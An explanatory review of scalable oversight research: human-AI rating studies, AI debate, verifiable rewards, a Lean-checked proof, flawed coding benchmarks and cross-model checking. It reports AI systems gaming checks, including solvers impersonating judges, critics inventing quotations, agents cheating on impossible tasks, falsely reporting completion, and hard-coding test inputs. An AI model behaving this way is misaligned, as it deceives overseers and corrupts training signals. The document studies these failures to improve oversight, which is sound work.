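Bowman and colleagues tested whether an ordinary chatbot helps people answer questions, using a design called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researcher checks their answers against a key. One task used exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other used questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to answer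 each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people working alone, which is what scalable oversight requires. But these figures come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task because that person did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. They couldn't learn this way if nobody knew the answer. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy did, and some of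 them accepted false claims that sounded confident.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied a more practical task, reviewing code. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

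In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. A second reviewer preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. But the assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so people contributed mainly by removing imaginary bugs.

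The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the report lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without such reports, second reviewers lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but they show that real training data contained errors that people could recognise with help.

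McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings, which would have been expensive, so their experiment can't show whether better reviews lead to better answers. They suggest that better reviews might not, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and if those are consistent, training can exploit them like any other systematic error.

They also found that critics which reported more problems caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, faced this trade-off when they built a later code reviewer for OpenAI, which by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. They value a comment by:

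P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. The team accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because engineers ignore a tool that interrupts them too often. They consider false alarms more acceptable in checks used during training.

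### Dividing the work between people and AI

By 2025, AI raters could beat typical crowdworkers at some judging tasks, which changes what people need help with. Jain and colleagues' AI rater checked factual sentences more accurately than a majority vote of crowdworkers, and they looked for sentences that people should still judge.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they used the crowdworkers' majority verdict instead. Later, other raters judged these sentences using search results and quotations that the AI had selected.

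| Who judged | The 280 uncertain sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences with evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The last arrangement made nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI alone, although people judged only 15% of the sentences. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing that it worked well on these same sentences, and because the raters who saw evidence came later, from a pool of people who had been practising. When raters with and without evidence were compared at the same time, evidence raised individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

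This division of work sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about, so they can't correct its confident errors. The percentages imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that people never saw. A developer who labels only the pairs a reward model is unsure about has the same problem.

### Why showing a verdict can backfire

It seems natural to show raters everything the AI has worked out, including its verdict. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of presenting the AI's work on uncertain sentences, each with its own group of raters, against a group without help. Most of them brought no significant improvement. The reason becomes clear when the AI's right and wrong verdicts are separated:

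| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right. But the AI was wrong on 39.5% of these sentences, so a drop of about 22 points on those would cancel the gain. Warnings that the verdict might be incorrect did not prevent over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Quotations let raters reach their own conclusions, and they helped when the AI was right without doing measurable harm when it was wrong.

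Even this benefit was gone by a third round with the same pool of raters. Evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. People without help now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Practice probably explains the change, although the less able raters may also have dropped out. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could keep using it after it has started to make their judgments worse.

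### A broader and less encouraging test

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, applied similar ideas to 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included detecting deception, recognising unsafe plans by AI agents and checking facts. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and usually used the most common answer among three raters. People alone were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time.

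Similar scores can hide different mistakes, so the researchers define two measures:

- opportunity = share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong
- risk = share of items on which people are wrong and the AI is right

People working alone were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). The AI alone scored 65.3%, so someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Replacing the AI's answer with the person's on every item would give 65.3% + 12.7% − 15.5% = 62.5%, which is what people scored alone.

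Two kinds of assistance made people's errors more like the AI's. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. People's overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%), but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong therefore fell to about 7%, so picking the better of the two answers every time would have given an accuracy of only about 72%. In the second, Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

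Offering alternatives did little to prevent over-reliance. On a dataset about lying, raters who chose from a list of answers couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, they picked the right one only 11% of the time. On one set of plans by AI agents, people without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while people with the two kinds of help recognised 81.2% and 84.9%.

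Choosing between the human and AI answers did not work well either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairs of judges, with several rules for each. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better judge of the pair. The confidence scores were too weak a guide. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

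Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons of people with and without help as observational, so the comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. The results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help on a dataset about bias, but 26 points lower with the list of answers on a set of factual questions.

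### Why did the two studies differ?

Rishub Jain was a joint first author of the earlier study and led the later one, so the two studies don't come from opposing groups of researchers. Both found evidence of over-reliance, in that people who see an AI's answers correct fewer of its errors.

The form of help is probably an important difference between the two studies. The successful assistant in the earlier study searched the web and showed quotations without giving a verdict. Both assistants in the later study showed answers, and neither could search the web. When Gemini split questions about different cultures into smaller ones, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

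The choice of tasks also matters. Jain and colleagues studied one task, on which their AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which an AI model scored below 70%, and they needed rules that worked across several of them. They tested those rules on items they had not used to set the rules. Their results better show what happens when a developer applies a general method to hard tasks, while Jain and colleagues' results show what careful design can achieve on one task.

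The fall in corrections matters more for training than the small changes in overall accuracy. If a chatbot and a rater's AI assistant make the same mistakes, and the rater accepts them, the reward model learns those mistakes from what look like human judgements.

### How debate is supposed to work

A single assistant can mislead a rater because nobody argues back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. For the lease, a debate could go as follows:

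1. One debater defends answer A, that the tenant may leave early, and quotes the clause on page 12.
2. The other defends answer B and quotes the schedule on page 71, which cancels this right after a late payment.
3. The first debater replies that the tenant has always paid on time.
4. The second debater cites the record of the late payment.
5. The judge reads the short exchange, checks the quoted passages and picks a winner.

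The debaters are trained in a zero-sum game, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge reads a few passages instead of 90 pages. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from computer science. A judge who directly checks a proposed solution can handle problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most theorists believe PSPACE is larger than NP.

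A board game with a limited number of moves shows why debate helps. A proof that the first player can force a win might have to list a reply to every possible sequence of moves, which would be far too long to check. But if two perfect players play a single game, the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. This depends on neither player ever missing the best move, which is a demanding assumption for real debaters.

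In an early experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Irving and colleagues report that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is weak evidence about debates in words, because words can be misquoted or misunderstood and pixels can't.

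### Debates with human judges

Two recent trials compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. People gave an answer before and after seeing the arguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 and 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o cited sources and answered the judge's questions over three rounds.

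In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

| Trial | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
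|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, debate helped people with sceptical views about as much as people with mainstream ones. People who started with the right answer were also more likely to keep it with debate than with a single adviser. When the adviser argued against them, they kept it only 49% of the time.

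The comparison with a single adviser overstates the benefit of debate, because the adviser was wrong half the time and few people would consult such a chatbot. The improvement over people's own first answers is better evidence that debate helps, but neither trial had a group that spent the same time reading the sources instead, so part of the gain may come from extra information.

The larger gain in the trial on scientific topics also calls for some caution. Its 507 participants took part in five experiments, with about a hundred in each. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise could be a return towards 50%, and its final score of 57.6% is only modestly above that level. When the researchers pooled people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate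 afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

Jain and colleagues also tried a kind of debate, in which raters saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy on the uncertain sentences. The two sides never replied to each other, so the setup lacked much of what is supposed to make debate work. The researchers also suspect raters may have ignored both arguments.

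### Can debate supply a training signal?

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so most experiments on this question use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. Their results are mixed. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

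Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. One model solved programming problems or logic puzzles and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the solver's defence. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the most useful kind of improvement for training, because accepted errors generally do more damage than rejected right answers.

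Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but tentative, because it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also found that the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single criticism gave most of the benefit with fewer steps, which makes their version of debate much like CriticGPT.

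Those debaters had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They used an answer key to measure accuracy, but not in the debate training.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. Staying near the peak is more valuable than the two extra points,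 because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, often without being caught. Giving the solver a second turn improved the judge's verdicts, even though the solver used that turn partly to write in capital letters and make accusations.

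This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a weak judge during training. Kenton and colleagues caution that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones on tasks that, unlike mathematics, lack definite answers. People may also have different weaknesses from an AI judge, and nobody has yet run a comparable experiment with human judges.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

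The best-known theoretical objection to debate concerns obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. The judge can check only a few steps and will probably find nothing wrong. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

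This undermines the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debater who is supposed to help the judge can't find the flaw either, so the judge's limits are not the only problem.

One reply is prover-estimator debate, a variant Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. The prover splits its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true, and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

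In the example, an estimator who can't find the bad step could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The prover can no longer win just because nobody has found the error. But a sound argument with 1,000 uncertain steps would also look weak, so the method works only for questions that have an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these estimates. It is unclear how many important questions have such an argument.

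Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem for any method that splits a hard judgement into easier ones. Most such methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly. In alignment research, one part might be to judge how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true.

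### Who checks the assistant?

People who can't judge an AI's outputs may not be able to judge its criticisms either. CriticGPT learned from human ratings, so it could have learned to write criticisms that only look good. A developer who trains a second critic to check the first has the same problem.

The usual answer is that people don't have to trust the assistant, because they can check what it reports. For example, they can read page 71 without knowing the critic's motives. Checkable evidence also helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the quotations were guaranteed to come from the web pages they cited.

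This works much less well when the assistant reports nothing. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. An answer it doesn't flag still has a 17% chance of being wrong. If the critic tends to miss the same errors as the chatbot and flags only 20% of the wrong answers, that chance is 44%. The rater sees the same empty report in both cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety.

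A critic also may not report every flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models were better at recognising poor summaries than at explaining what was wrong with them, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models grew.

OpenAI's later code reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes the code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots, which are hard to measure. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the AI, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the AI's code, though they admit they have no clean way to measure it. These percentages only cover problems the reviewer commented on, so they leave out any errors the model missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

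A critic from another company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In data collected by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Someone who always chose correctly between the two models' judgements would have scored 74.9% on the test items, compared with at least 78.1% when choosing between people's judgements and either model's. People's unassisted judgements are valuable partly because people make different errors from models, so a developer could record a rater's own verdict before showing any AI advice.

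Debate is another answer because it rewards a critic for reporting flaws. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. During training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. However, a critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing flaws throughout training. The researchers call these instructions a relatively mild test, and a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

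Developers can estimate how much an assistant misses by planting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did. The bugs their contractors planted were more severe and harder to spot than the mistakes people had already caught in ChatGPT's code, so the test was demanding. But the contractors could plant only bugs they understood, so an assistant that finds those may still miss mistakes that no contractor would think of making.

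## Can training avoid human judgement of hard outputs?

Critics and debates still require somebody to give a verdict. A developer can instead reward a system using an automatic check, train it on easier tasks and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones, or have another AI rate its outputs. Each option reduces human judgement in training, but people still have to decide what the check, the easier task or the AI rater should measure.

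### Rewards from automatic checks

A verifiable reward comes from a program, which might compare an answer with a key, run a test suite or check a proof. The program replaces the reward model, and training otherwise works much as it does in RLHF. In one common method, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes, the policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt counts towards the update by:

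weight = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the two that pass the tests get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. Subtracting the average reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each passing program a weight of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem. An incorrect program that passes the tests gets the same +1.73 as a correct one.

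Somebody still has to write the answer key or the tests, but a program can then use that one careful judgement to grade any number of attempts. A property lawyer could spend three hours deciding whether the tenant may leave early, and a program could compare every later answer with the lawyer's. Because the answer is yes or no and the program could not check the explanation, a lucky guess would be rewarded as much as a careful reading.

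### A proof that nobody had to follow

Mathematics provides the strongest case for automatic checks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

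Nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, so the communities relied on Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every proof, and on several independently written checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

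Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could explain how it worked. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that a separate set of checks had finished without errors by 21 November. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft dated the next day, still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

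The checkers are programs too, and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked to. Breitner's remedy was a checker proven unable to accept a false theorem. Two checkers of this kind accepted Alpöge's proof.

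### What people still have to read

A checker confirms that a proof is valid for a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is worse, because the proof will pass and readers may believe it settles the harder question.

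The Riemann hypothesis was relatively safe from this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts had vetted the statement, and nobody could have tailored it to a proof that did not yet exist. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

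Other statements are much harder to vet. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The crucial definitions for an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups took about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. About 38 of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that this code did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

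Formal proof greatly reduces what people have to judge, since even 5,600 lines are far fewer than 17 million. But it only helps when someone can write the goal as a formal statement, and nobody knows how to do that for good legal advice.

### When the tests are wrong

Most code has tests instead of proofs, and tests cover only some inputs. If a bug affects one input in a hundred, thirty tests on random inputs will miss it 74% of the time, and even 300 will miss it 5% of the time.

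Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. This percentage applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they looked suspicious, but it means that at least 16% of the whole set was flawed.

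Over a third of the audited problems had tests that required details the problem description never mentioned. One test would fail any solution that did not contain a function called get_annotation. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for features nobody had asked for. These tests reject correct solutions, which is usually less harmful in training than accepting wrong ones. But they can also reward a model for remembering the original solution, because a model that has seen it can include the unmentioned details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the release notes where the required detail had appeared.

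OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 tasks were also broken. In some, the tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass, which is the more dangerous flaw and the easiest for training to exploit. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while AI agents that reviewed the same tasks put the figure at 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the AI reviewers missed more than half of the tasks with this flaw.

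Both sets were built to measure models rather than train them, and a developer may write better tests for training. But reviewers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for these flaws, so careful human review is evidently not enough to remove them.

### When models game the tests

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between passing tests and producing software that works. It gives coding agents a description of a program and a set of visible tests that exercise each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the features, as real users would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

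The gap overstates deliberate cheating, since an agent can make an honest mistake when combining two features that each work alone. This distinction matters less for training, because a visible test rewards both kinds of failure.

Other studies measure cheating directly. In one that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In another, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because honest work can never pass. But Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, also found cheating when agents were simply told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to copy, 33% of the agents cheated.

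Hidden tests help as long as the policy gets no information about them. If a developer uses their results as a reward, each update reveals something about the tests, and the policy can learn to exploit their gaps too. A developer therefore needs some tests that never influence training, and somebody has to judge whether those tests cover what users want.

### Generalising from tasks people can judge

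A developer who can't check hard tasks could train on easier ones and hope that the model applies what it learned. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known test of this idea in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people:

1. A weak model learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
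2. A strong model trains on the weak model's labels.
3. Another copy of the strong model trains on correct labels, which shows what it could have achieved.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

recovered share = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 78% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones. Training on weak labels then recovers 18 of the 30 percentage points between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels, a share of 60%. A share of zero would mean that the strong model had learned only to imitate the weak one.

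The strong model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate what is wanted. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when it was trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor and a method that encouraged it to favour its own confident answers. It recovered much less of its full ability when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

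These models are now outdated, but an objection that Burns and colleagues raised themselves still applies. The strong model ignored many of the small model's errors partly because they were hard to imitate. Human errors may be easier to imitate, since models have read a vast amount of human writing. If a supervisor mislabels a random fifth of a set of leases, a strong model may find that reading the whole lease explains most of the labels. If the supervisor instead mislabels every lease with an important schedule near the end, the model can match all the labels by ignoring everything after page 12.

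By 2026, AI agents were doing research that aimed to raise the recovered share. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite this work, warn that agents may later invent such measures themselves, and that a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

Some people in the industry expect models that train on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to become good at uncheckable ones too. Models' skill at writing seems to support this, because no program can check an essay's style. Bowkis and colleagues argue instead that models write well because people can judge most writing fairly reliably, which let developers train on it directly. If so, this skill is little evidence of how models will do on tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues also think training for those tasks has made minimal progress, and cite a 2025 assessment by Leike.

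Models can also carry cheating over to new tasks. Vaid gave a new problem and an empty record of earlier work to agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully. Of these agents, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheating. They picked up the habit from messages rather than training, so this is only indirect evidence about what training on flawed tests would teach. It does show that behaviour can generalise from one checkable task to the next while the quality of the work does not.

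### Why success is hard to confirm

Calculating the recovered share requires correct labels, both to train the comparison model and to score the results. A developer has no such labels for a task that nobody can grade. The model's answers would look good to its supervisors whether it had generalised perfectly or learned to imitate their mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem with honesty. A developer wants a model that can design experiments to reveal whether an AI is honest, but trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests because predictions are easier to score. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and still learn little about honesty. To find out whether this had happened, the developer would have to judge the model's new experiments, which was too hard to begin with.

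They suggest two kinds of practice task with known answers: sandwiching, as Bowman and colleagues did, or research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Either would show whether a method works within the range of human expertise. Beyond that range, developers would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, and nobody has one yet.

### How well AI models check one another

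The third way to reduce human judgement is to have an AI judge the outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The checkers accepted most correct solutions, but how many wrong ones they caught depended heavily on which model had written them. In mathematics, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of a fairly weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a much stronger model's.

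Weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed their errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the resulting solution looked sound, although nobody had trained the models to fool a checker.

The effect on training depends on how often each model is wrong. If the checker accepts every right solution and catches errors at the rates above, the results would be:

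| Model that wrote the solutions | Wrong before checking | Errors caught | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 68% | 24% |
| Stronger, on harder problems | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| Stronger, on the same problems | 20% | 17% | 17% |

The stronger model's accepted solutions are still the most reliable in the last case, but the checker contributed almost nothing to that. As models improve, a fixed checker contributes less to reliability, and a developer who moves on to harder problems loses protection against wrong solutions.

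A better checker does not always solve this. Zhou and colleagues found that, on problems of medium difficulty, checkers that were better at solving the problems were also better at checking answers to them. On hard mathematics, checking improved a little and then levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The models tested are now out of date, and today's would do much better on the same problems. The more durable finding is that a stronger checker helps less on problems near the limit of what models can do.

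The benefit also depends on the kind of task. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a check that takes little compute, in which a second model reads an answer and assigns a probability to each word. If one model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that expects 1941 will give "1942" a low probability. On multiple-choice questions, the second model gave wrong answers a lower probability than right ones 73% of the time, while the first model's own uncertainty was higher for wrong answers only 59% of the time.

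On those questions, it made no clear difference whether the second model was more capable than the first. A model of the same size from another company could work just as well, because it had different gaps in its knowledge. On open-ended questions, a more capable second model did help. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions all had known answers, so it is uncertain how far these results extend to hard tasks. But they suggest that a developer choosing an AI rater should consider how much it differs from the model being rated, as well as how capable it is.

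### When checkers share errors

Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent. If they always missed the same errors, the second would add nothing. Real models fall between these cases. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Anthropic's and Google's models resembled each other more than a model's errors resembled people's. Gorbett and Jana's check cannot detect a falsehood that both models have learned.

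Some methods do without even the second model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes rewards based on how often a model's own attempts agree. The most common answer counts as right, and training makes it more common. This helps if the model is usually right, for the same reason majority votes help with independent raters. If a model misreads the lease in seven attempts out of ten, the same method teaches it to misread the lease every time, and agreement rises to 100%. The survey warns that rewards become more vulnerable to such errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

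### Judging whether an AI is safe

Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when all these methods are applied to an important task that is hard to judge. In the plan they examine, AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable generation of agents is safe. The outcome is an overall assessment of the probability that the new system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The new system then helps to assess its successor.

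Much of this work, such as writing code for an experiment, is easy to check. But the assessment also includes fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Some of these are easy to judge, like deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. It is much harder to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a far more capable one.

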